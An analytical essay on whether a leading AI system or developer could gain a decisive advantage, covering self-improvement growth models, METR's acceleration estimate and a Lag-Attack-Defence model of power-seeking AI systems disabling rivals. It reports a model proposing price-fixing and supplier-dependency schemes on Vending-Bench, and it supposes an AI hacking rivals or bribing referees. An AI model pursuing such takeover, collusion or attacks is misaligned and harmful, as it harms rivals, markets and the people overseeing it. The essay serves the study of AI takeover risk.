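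Some models try to gain power over their competitors as well as outsell them. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. A strategy like this can turn a small business lead into control over a rival, and final bank balances measure that control poorly.

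All these models may play far below the best possible level. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the solo version, more than five times Opus 5's average. A system that played that well might beat today's models by much more than they beat one another.

### How far the games carry over

Skill counts most when both sides can see everything, start roughly equal and make many decisions, as in chess. A single game gives the weaker player dozens of chances to go wrong. In the queen-for-knight games, people who beat Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so Leela could start well behind and still come back if its opponent made enough small errors.

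The better model gained a modest advantage in the bargaining experiments, because one side had private information and the sides often started from very unequal positions. A worse position could easily cancel that advantage. War and politics are more like these experiments than like chess. States hide their forces, start with very different resources, and make some decisions only once. The weaker side may also find allies partway through, which a chess player can't do.

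The games may also understate what a leading AI could do. Even a brilliant seller can't take more from a buyer than the deal is worth to the buyer, who can walk away, but a country under attack can't walk away from the war. The rules of a game also stop the better player from using most of its abilities. Leela can't break into its opponent's computer or bribe the referee, but a leading AI might do both.

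The size of the gap matters too. Leela is much further ahead of a grandmaster than GPT-5.2 is of GPT-5-mini. A superintelligence facing unaided humans might be in Leela's position, while one facing rivals a few months behind would be closer to GPT-5.2's. It would probably do better than those rivals in most negotiations, but might still lose to one with a stronger position or more computers.

Most of the experiments also return to the same starting position after each contest. Leela starts each game without its rook, however many it has won. By contrast, a leading AI could use the money or computers it won in one contest to start the next with more resources.

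## Whether a lead grows or shrinks

A leader that reinvests its gains extends its lead only if it grows faster than rivals that are also reinvesting. Suppose the nearest rival always reaches each level of capability six months after the leader. Over several years, the gap in capability could still widen enormously, hold steady or almost close, depending on whether growth speeds up, stays constant or slows down.

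### What a six-month lag is worth

Let x be a system's capability on some scale where "twice as capable" has a meaning, such as the length of the tasks it can finish. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so the speed of progress depends on x itself:

dx/dt = k × x^p

Here k is a constant and p describes the returns to self-improvement. If p is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, it improves more than twice as fast, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

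If capability grows exponentially with a doubling time d, a leader that is ahead by a time L is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival. The ratio stays constant, but it depends heavily on d.

If p is 2, and we choose units that make k equal to 1, the leader's capability is x = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T. Real capability can't be infinite, so the formula must fail before T, but it could hold for a while. The laggard follows the same curve a time L later, so the leader is 1 + L/(T − t) times as capable, a ratio that rises as t approaches T.

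If p is 0, capability grows by the same amount every year. The ratio is then t/(t − L), where t is the time since the leader started from zero. The ratio falls towards one as t increases.

| How capability grows | Leader's capability relative to a rival six months behind |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1.4 times |
| Doubles every three months | 4 times |
| Doubles every month | 64 times |
| Faster than exponentially (p = 2) | 1.5 times a year before T, 7 times a month before, 27 times a week before |
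| By the same amount every year (p = 0) | 2 times after one year, 1.05 times after ten |

In METR's recent figures, the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, when the leader can do a 40-hour task, a rival six months behind can do one of about 13 hours. If the doubling time fell to a month, the same rival would manage only about 38 minutes. So a race can look close for years and then stop being close if progress speeds up, even if the rival stays six months behind.

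### What a leader needs in order to pull away

The effect of a lag depends mostly on how long it is relative to one cycle of self-improvement, the time an AI takes to design, train and test its successor. If each cycle takes a time c and raises capability by a fraction g, a leader that is ahead by a time L is (1 + g)^(L/c) times as capable as its rival. With three-month cycles that each add 50%, a six-month lag gives the leader two extra cycles and makes it 2.25 times as capable. With weekly cycles that each add only 10%, the same lag gives it 26 extra cycles and makes it about 12 times as capable.

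An AI could improve itself within hours, as Yudkowsky pictures, only if each round of improvement were very short. Training a large model now takes months, and an AI that thinks of a better training method still has to wait for the training to finish. It can improve the tools and instructions around a model much faster, but nobody knows how much such changes can achieve without retraining.

The returns to self-improvement are even harder to pin down. They depend on whether AI improves faster than its research problems get harder, and diminishing returns don't settle that. Each further cut in a language model's prediction errors requires multiplying the computing power, which suggests a p below 1, but Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, shows why this inference needs care. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that by 2014 it took about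 18 times as many researchers to keep the doublings going as in the early 1970s. Over the same period, the number of components on a chip rose roughly a millionfold. If the chips had been doing the research, and had become better at it in proportion to their number of components, their gains would have far outpaced the growing difficulty, and progress would have sped up.

Whether a lead grows also depends on which part of AI development speeds up. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops: AI could improve AI software, chip technology or chip production. A company could run the software loop in its existing data centres, and a short lead would matter most there. Better chips and more chips require factories, machines and suppliers in many countries, so those loops would probably be slower and give more parties some control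 over them.

Finally, the leader has to turn its ability into power before its rivals reach the same stage. It may be able to break into their computers within weeks, but winning elections or buying up an industry takes years. Rivals can also be slow to respond. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* points out that two years passed between a defector's revelations about the secret Soviet biological weapons programme and the first foreign inspections. If a government took that long to respond to a six-month lead, the situation would have changed before it acted.

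### Leads in time and leads in ideas

Kokotajlo used his claim that a thirty-year lead could have been enough to take over the world in 1910 as part of an argument about AI. In his 2019 essay, he supposed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. The lead needed to take over should then shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Technology projects often have leads of about that length, so he put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at over 30%. The project could use everyone else's published ideas as well as its own secret ones, so it wouldn't have to out-invent the rest of the world combined.

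A few months later he found the mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" means "decisive strategic advantage"). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 secret ideas and its rival finds 30 ideas a year, which puts the rival three years behind. If AI makes everyone's research ten times faster, the rival finds 300 a year and is less than four months behind. The speedup therefore cuts both the lead time the leader needs and the lead time it has to a tenth.

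His analogy is two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The cars represent projects that rely only on their own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind provided 90% of both cars' acceleration. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

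So the share of progress that the leader makes alone and keeps to itself is crucial. Kokotajlo still thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company. He also still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if somebody could keep it. One reader suggested that keeping a lead might be easier than in the past, since leaks and spying depend on people and won't speed up as much as the research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

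### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A leader might be able to dominate without attacking anyone if its economy grew large enough. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores this route and describes its conclusions as tentative. Rich countries' economies now grow roughly exponentially, so an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same rate. But if AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to build more AI and robots, which produce more output. Growth could then become faster than exponential, and the larger economy would grow at a higher rate than the smaller one.

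Forethought illustrates this with the p = 2 law. Suppose two countries that don't trade start with 60% and 40% of the world's output. When the larger country is 90% of the way to its own T, it produces six times as much as the smaller one, or 86% of the total. When it is 99% of the way, it produces 98%.

The simple version fails when countries trade freely, because they then grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if all the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share if it led on AI. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and by the essay's estimate, a comparable rise would bring the American share to about 70%. (A share of 25% can't rise eightfold,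 but multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives 73%.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

Breaking off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought considers a case in which every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. A country that produced more than half of the world's output would still do so, and if its economy then doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It might even get what it wanted just by threatening to stop trading.

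But members of a winning bloc would have reason to hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later shut out the other 25. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away. The excluded 49 would also probably resist becoming irrelevant, but Forethought deliberately leaves out military responses.

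Even a huge economic lead might not last. When the leader reached the limits of what technology allows, its growth would slow and others would catch up, as in the bottom row of the table above. Forethought argues that the leader could first claim resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. That would give it a permanent advantage in resources, even after others matched its technology.

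A single company would find all this much harder. If a company with a monopoly on advanced AI acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the world's factories, machines and other physical capital are worth now. Forethought expected capital to double about once a year after AI reaches human level, so it thought the company probably wouldn't succeed. It later added that monthly doubling would be more plausible after a rapid run of software improvements. The company would also need its own government to let it do this, and the Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic suggests that it wouldn't.

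### How close the leading developers are

In public rankings, the lead has often been short-lived. Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* (2026) describes how xAI's Grok 4.1 took first place on the LMArena leaderboard in November 2025 with a score of 1,483. LMArena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Google's Gemini 3 took over within a day, with 1,501. Under the chess rating formula, an 18-point gap means people would prefer Gemini 3's answer about 53% of the time, so the two models were close to equal.

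Longer leads are also possible. Understanding AI reports that, by METR's estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could do tasks that take a programmer 12 hours. That was twice the figure for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, so a doubling in two months put Anthropic about six weeks ahead of the trend.

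Claude Mythos Preview, the model that broke HAWK, was a bigger jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress, at the old pace, in two months. If rivals had kept to that pace, this would have put Anthropic about six months further ahead. The essay suggests, however, that much of the gain may have come from Mythos being larger than its predecessors and trained with more computing power. Anthropic can't repeat that step every two months, so progress might slow again. The company may also tune its models more to its own tests than to other people's, which would make the jump look larger than it was.

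Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a released capability stays exclusive. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model.

All these comparisons leave out models that developers haven't released. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this omission hides the recent acceleration. A chart of only Anthropic's public models can still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but a chart that includes the internal models can't. A rival that measured its lag from public releases could therefore be further behind than it thought.

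### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on whether self-improvement has begun comes from an outside investigation of Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

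The main measure combines many test results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The lower figure could mean the tests had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

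METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration but stressed how uncertain this was. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was much more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

The estimate surprised many people who follow this closely. In early 2025, AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down in one of METR's trials, and in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR was cautious about newer signs that the effect had reversed. Anthropic was less surprised. In a public document in August, it had put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate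 just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher.

If one company doubles its pace, we can judge little about who will pull ahead until we know the pace at the others. Kokotajlo's example of two cars can be worked through with real speeds from METR's chart. As 杨 describes the chart, the score used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29. Suppose a rival started six months, or 7.5 points, behind Anthropic. If the rival kept to the old pace, the gap would grow by 14 points every year. If it sped up in the same way six months after Anthropic did, the gap would stop growing at 14.5 points, which at the new pace is still six months.

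Some of the acceleration is certainly shared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. Every major developer now builds them, so this part of the speed-up helps them all, like the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy, and gives nobody a lasting lead.

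METR's report also led the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, to bring its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the use of AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. They point out that making each employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress much less, because research also depends on computing power, which more productive employees don't create.

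All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their simpler extrapolations mostly point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. That date deserves less trust, because only three months earlier even the most aggressive version of the model gave a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. The other forecasts don't depend on the model being right, and they still leave little time for a developer that is behind to catch up before cycles of improvement get shorter.

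### What spreads capability and what concentrates it

Britain tried and failed to keep the inventions of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, left for America in 1789, and helped found the American textile industry.

AI researchers can also change employers, and copying an AI can be easier than copying a mill. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it ran before answering. According to Forethought, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. When a developer sells access to its model, competitors can also collect the model's answers and train their own models on them, a method called *distillation*. Chips and robots can't be kept secret once customers can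 take them apart.

Selling AI also spreads the technology it makes possible. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems' advice abroad, for example to German manufacturers. German factories might then produce the first advanced robots, which would build the next generation there. Forethought therefore expects technology to spread widely by default, and thinks a leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent that spread. The American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales, probably while Chinese companies were offering to supply the same customers.

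Developers are already holding back some of what they know. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Kokotajlo assumes in his model that a leader hoards ideas in this way. A developer can also sell one model while keeping a better one for its own research, so it no longer has to choose between earning money and staying ahead.

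Computing power is harder to copy than ideas. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies put around 10,000 times as much computing power into their own use of AI as ordinary users do. A lagging developer with the same model but far fewer chips could run fewer experiments. Successful developers also attract money to buy more chips. Export controls similarly leave some countries with fewer chips than others, and Forethought thinks extending the current controls is the most likely way for a group of countries to outgrow its rivals.

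Theft could quickly erase much of a lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader expected spying to get much harder once AIs do all the research, because no human would know the important secrets and a spy couldn't get a job in a data centre staffed by AIs. Both views could be right if the danger of theft is greatest just before research becomes fully automated, while hundreds of people still have access.

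A rival that steals the leader's model catches up, but only briefly. If it has fewer chips and its research runs at half the leader's pace, it will be six months behind a year later, unless it steals the next model too.

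## Whether attack comes before defence

A rival that is six months behind, or that has just stolen the leader's AI model, is safe only if it can protect itself before the leader strikes. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defence model of this race, the outcome depends entirely on how long the leader needs to prepare an attack and how long the rival needs to prepare a defence.

### The basic rule

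In the model, two power-seeking AI systems each go through a "takeoff", which ends when a system pursues its goals autonomously and is capable enough to plan an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disables any rival that has no defence in place, and a finished defence always works. The model has four durations:

- **Takeoff time (TT)** is how long a takeoff lasts. It is the same for both systems.
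- **Lag time (LT)** is how long after the leader's takeoff begins the rival's takeoff begins.
- **Attack time (AT)** is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time (DT)** is how long the rival needs to plan and finish a defence.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack after TT + AT days. The rival starts LT days later, so its defence is ready after LT + TT + DT days. The leader wins if

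TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

AT < LT + DT

If an attack takes 60 days, a defence takes 20 and the rival lags by 30 days, the rival is ready after 50 days and survives. If its defence took 31 days, it would be ready after 61 days and would lose.

The rule favours the leader even when attack and defence take equally long. If both take 40 days and the rival is one day behind, the attack comes on day 40 but the defence isn't ready until day 41. To be ready in time, the rival must prepare its defence in less than the attack time minus the lag. If the lag is longer than the attack time, even an instant defence comes too late, because the rival is still in its takeoff when the attack arrives.

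Bostrom thought the shape of the takeoff mattered. In his example, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to a crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would have a strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape makes no difference in their model, where an early enough attack always succeeds, however capable the two sides are. They accept that it would matter if greater capability raised the chance of winning. That assumption seems more realistic, since the same six-month lag can leave the leader slightly or vastly more capable. Takeoff time also cancels out only if it is the same for both systems, and a rival that copies the leader's methods might need less.

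Anything that slows preparation on both sides without lengthening the lag helps the rival. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader's attack is ready one day before the rival's defence. If a shortage of resources makes both take 50% longer, the attack is ready after 150 days and the defence after 126. Faster preparation on both sides would help the leader, unless the lag also shrank, which Kokotajlo came to expect.

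### Adding uncertainty

Nobody knows how long the lag, attack time or defence time would be, but a rough ranking of the three is enough to set a minimum for the leader's chance of winning. The leader is certain to win unless attack time is the longest, which happens in only two of the six possible orders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences that take days. This person might put a combined probability of 92% on the other four orders, so the leader's chance would be at least 92%.

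A more precise method gives each duration an average and a standard deviation. Suppose attack time (AT) averages 60 days, lag (LT) 30 and defence time (DT) 45, with standard deviations of 20, 10 and 20 days. If the three are independent and normally distributed, the leader's margin, LT + DT − AT, averages 30 + 45 − 60 = 15 days, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 20² + 20²) = 30 days. The leader wins if the margin is above zero. Zero is half a standard deviation below the average, so the leader's chance of winning is about 0.69.

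The table keeps the same standard deviations and changes one average at a time.

| Case | Attack | Lag | Defence | Leader's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 days | 30 days | 45 days | 69% |
| Defence takes as long as attack | 60 | 30 | 60 | 84% |
| Rival gets a 30-day head start on defence | 60 | 30 | 15 | 31% |
| Three-month lag | 60 | 90 | 45 | 99% |
| Attack takes twice as long | 120 | 30 | 45 | 7% |

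The third row reflects one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's proposals, that engineers find and fix a system's weaknesses before its takeoff ends. If this gives defence a head start as long as its lag behind attack, the two are ready at the same time.

The result also depends on the assumption that attack and defence times are independent. They might instead rise and fall together, for instance because both depend on how fast AI systems can work. If they were perfectly correlated, their uncertainties would cancel and the leader's chance in the starting case would be 93%.

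All these inputs are invented. There is some evidence about lags, such as Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months, but nobody has comparable evidence on how long an AI would need to disable a rival permanently. If it would need years, a three-month lag hardly matters.

### When the leader can choose not to attack

So far the leader attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let each system weigh up its options. If V is the value the leader places on winning, F on attacking and failing, N on not attacking, and p is its chance of success, it attacks when

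pV + (1 − p)F > N, which means p > (N − F) / (V − F)

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader, leaving its rival alone is worth 60, and a failed attack is worth F. If failure is only slightly worse than leaving the rival alone, so that F is 50, the leader attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 20%. It needs a chance above 60% if F is 0, and above 80% if F is −100. A leader with a 69% chance would attack in the first two cases but not in the third.

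So the risk of a damaging failure protects the rival, whether the harm comes from lost trade or retaliation. But the value of peace also matters. If the leader expects its rival to overtake it, leaving the rival alone might be worth only 30. The threshold in the third case then falls from 80% to 65%, and the leader attacks after all. The rival could also help the leader by choosing not to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is unlikely, because the rival would lose much less by defending itself than by being destroyed.

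Letting the two systems switch roles changes little. A rival that attacks the leader succeeds only if LT + AT < DT, because the lag now delays the attack. With the averages from the starting case, the rival's attack would be ready after 90 days and the leader's defence after 45. The rival would also have no defence in the meantime, so it does better to defend. However, the possibility that it might attack makes the leader slightly more inclined to strike first.

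Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think the leader would rarely choose to defend, because a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence. This is hard to believe of a contest between nuclear powers, where a failed attack could be catastrophic for the attacker.

Uncertainty about who is ahead makes a single winner less likely. Suppose a system knows that one side is 30 days ahead but gives itself only a 50% chance of being that side. If an attack takes 60 days and a defence takes 45, its attack would succeed if it were ahead and fail against a defended rival if it were behind, so its chance of success is 50% rather than 100%. If it is behind and attacks, the leader may also destroy it before it finishes. Defending is safer, though it isn't always enough. If the system is ahead, its defence is ready long before its rival could attack. If it is behind, its defence is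 ready 75 days after the leader started, but the leader could attack after 60, so it survives only if the leader is slow or holds back because it is just as unsure of its position. Developers that keep their best models secret may already be creating this uncertainty.

Extra rivals make a single winner less likely too, because the leader has to beat all of them. With an independent 69% chance against each, it would beat two rivals 48% of the time and five only about 16% of the time. It would also have to divide its effort, which lengthens every attack. But the chances are independent only if the rivals have different weaknesses. If all five ran the same software, the leader might disable them all through one flaw, and its chance could stay close to 69%. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that having varied rivals improves safety, as having many does.

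### What the model leaves out

One reader of the draft expected more realistic models to favour the leader further, because a leader can use its information and resources in many ways besides a single "attack" or "defence". It could buy up the chips its rivals need, spy on their defences, or protect itself while it prepares to strike. In the model, these moves lengthen the lag or shorten the attack time. A rival also has extra moves, such as stealing the leader's model or threatening to sabotage its data centres. The reader is probably right about moves that take money and computing power, since the leader is likely to have more of both, but threatening sabotage takes much less of either.

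The model also rules out bargaining. War harms both sides, so two rational opponents should usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that they may fight anyway if they have reasons to mislead each other about their strength, or if they can't trust each other to keep the deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions apply here. A laggard that gave up some of its computers in exchange for peace would be weaker, and the leader could still attack it the following month.

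Another suggestion from the same discussion was that AI systems might be able to make agreements they cannot break, which would remove Fearon's second condition. But two systems bound in this way would act together on a compromise between their goals, with better terms for the stronger one, and they could amount to a singleton under Bostrom's definition. Bargaining might therefore prevent a war and still not leave several independent powers. The rival would be more likely to stay independent if the leader kept an ordinary agreement because it valued trade.

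Bargaining would also weaken Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's recommendation to give each system less information about its opponents, so that none is confident enough to attack. They acknowledge that many political scientists would advise the opposite, because opponents who know each other's strength find it easier to agree on terms.

Finally, each side in the model gets one move, and a finished defence lasts forever. Real software keeps changing, and an update that fixes one flaw can introduce another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein based their account of attack and defence on cybersecurity, and they doubt that it fits a conflict between AI and humanity, which would look more like a conventional war. The same doubt applies to AI systems that belong to states, because wiping every copy of a country's best model would not disarm its submarines.

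### Why more effort can help attackers first

Their main reason for expecting attacks to be faster than defences also comes from cybersecurity. If an attacker and a defender each have time to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, so the attacker can get in. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) works out what happens as both sides put in more effort.

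Imagine software with N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D. The attacker can expect to have

S = A × (N − D) / N

flaws that still work. The table shows the result for software with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Working flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

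When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding software flaws, the attackers benefit at first, because the defenders have missed most of what the attackers find. Later the defenders benefit, because few flaws are left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, software should become less secure for a while and then more secure.

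The second stage may arrive very late for a defender that can't tolerate a single break-in. When the defender has fixed 90 of the 100 flaws, an attacker needs to find only ten to expect one that still works, which takes a ninth of the defender's effort. This advantage could help a laggard as much as a leader, since the leader's systems have flaws too.

Ground invasions follow the same pattern in another of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models. An attacker can strike at any of ten places along a border and loses two units for every defending unit it meets. If each side has enough troops to fill two places, the attacker concentrates its troops in two while the defender spreads its own over all ten, and 60% of the attackers get through. If each side has enough to fill five, none of the attackers get through.

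Missiles are probably an exception. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and four out of five hit, two missiles out of ten get through, or 20 out of 100. The attacker does better as the numbers grow, and the defender can't keep adding interceptors because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from sure, but they think swarms of defensive drones might avoid this problem because drones can hover and coordinate.

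Biology may favour attackers as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attack already has the advantage there and that AI may increase it. A lead in capability might not help the defender. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable AI might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one had helped to design. If so, a weaker rival could threaten the leader.

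So there is no single attack time or defence time to put into the Lag-Attack-Defence model. The leader can choose the kind of attack its rivals are least prepared for, while they have to prepare for every kind. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that technologies have no built-in balance between attack and defence, because their effect depends mostly on strategy and politics. Even a purely defensive technology can be dangerous, because a state that has nearly finished a missile shield may frighten its rivals into attacking while they still can.

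### Software flaws in 2026

So far, AI has changed attack and defence most visibly in software. Researchers record newly found flaws in a public list, where each entry is called a CVE. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year, according to the German site KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

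Attackers have used few of these flaws. VulnCheck knows of attacks on about 1.4% of them, down from the 1.9% that its *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* gives for the first half of 2025. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people found with AI, or 1.3%, which is no higher than the share for other flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concluded that frontier AI is for now more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

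This is good evidence against the fear that every new flaw would soon lead to an attack. It is weaker evidence about a leading AI, because the list contains only flaws that somebody has reported. If a state were saving twenty secret flaws for one large attack, those flaws would not appear in these figures until it used them.

Even if attackers exploit only a small share of disclosed flaws, the number they exploit can grow as disclosures increase. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. They attributed the increase mainly to attacks on flaws that developers had already announced and fixed. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, perhaps with an AI's help, to work out what was fixed,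 and then target anyone who hasn't installed the update. According to VulnCheck, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defence time therefore includes finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix, and AI has sped up the finding most. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. The company also reports flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of them. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) describes Garrity's analysis of the ledger, which on 2 November listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, about 22 for every fix.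 In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity adds that Anthropic's count of possible flaws had risen by 11,813 since early September, and the number of fixes by 15.

These figures make the gap look somewhat worse than it is. Nobody has checked most of the 37,966 possible flaws. Outside reviewers had looked at 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Confirmed fixes had risen to 629 by 30 November, but that was still only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects.

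People are the main bottleneck. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 possible security flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some reports waste their time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports because they didn't describe real security flaws, and rated six others as minor.

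Flaws are also becoming harder to keep secret. From January 2027, Anthropic will give developers 30 days instead of 90 to deal with a serious flaw before it publishes the details. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that automated tools might lead attackers and defenders to discover the same flaws, and showed that this would favour the defender. But in their model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. If a fix takes three months and an attacker's model finds the same flaw after one, finding it first has not protected the defender.

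A contest between AI systems might go differently, because a system that wrote, tested and installed its own fixes would not have to wait for people. But its owner would have to trust it to change critical software without review, and a bad fix could do as much damage as an attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that defenders at ordinary companies will gain their eventual advantage only if they invest, and that organisations that are slow to update may stay exposed to attackers who already have better AI.

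The leading developer may be among the quickest to defend itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes repairs to Anthropic's own systems, which it can make without an outside maintainer's agreement. Those issues may be much less serious than the flaws in the ledger, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a leading developer can use its best model on its own code months before anyone else has a model as good, while a rival that depends on open-source software may have to wait for a volunteer to read the bug report.

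## What one dominant system or several would mean for people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built their model of attack and defence because they think people would probably be safer with several surviving AI systems than with one that had disabled the rest. They call this judgement tentative. Other researchers worry that people would be caught in fights between rival systems, or that the systems would cooperate at people's expense. Some think people could lose control of their future even if no system ever dominated the others.

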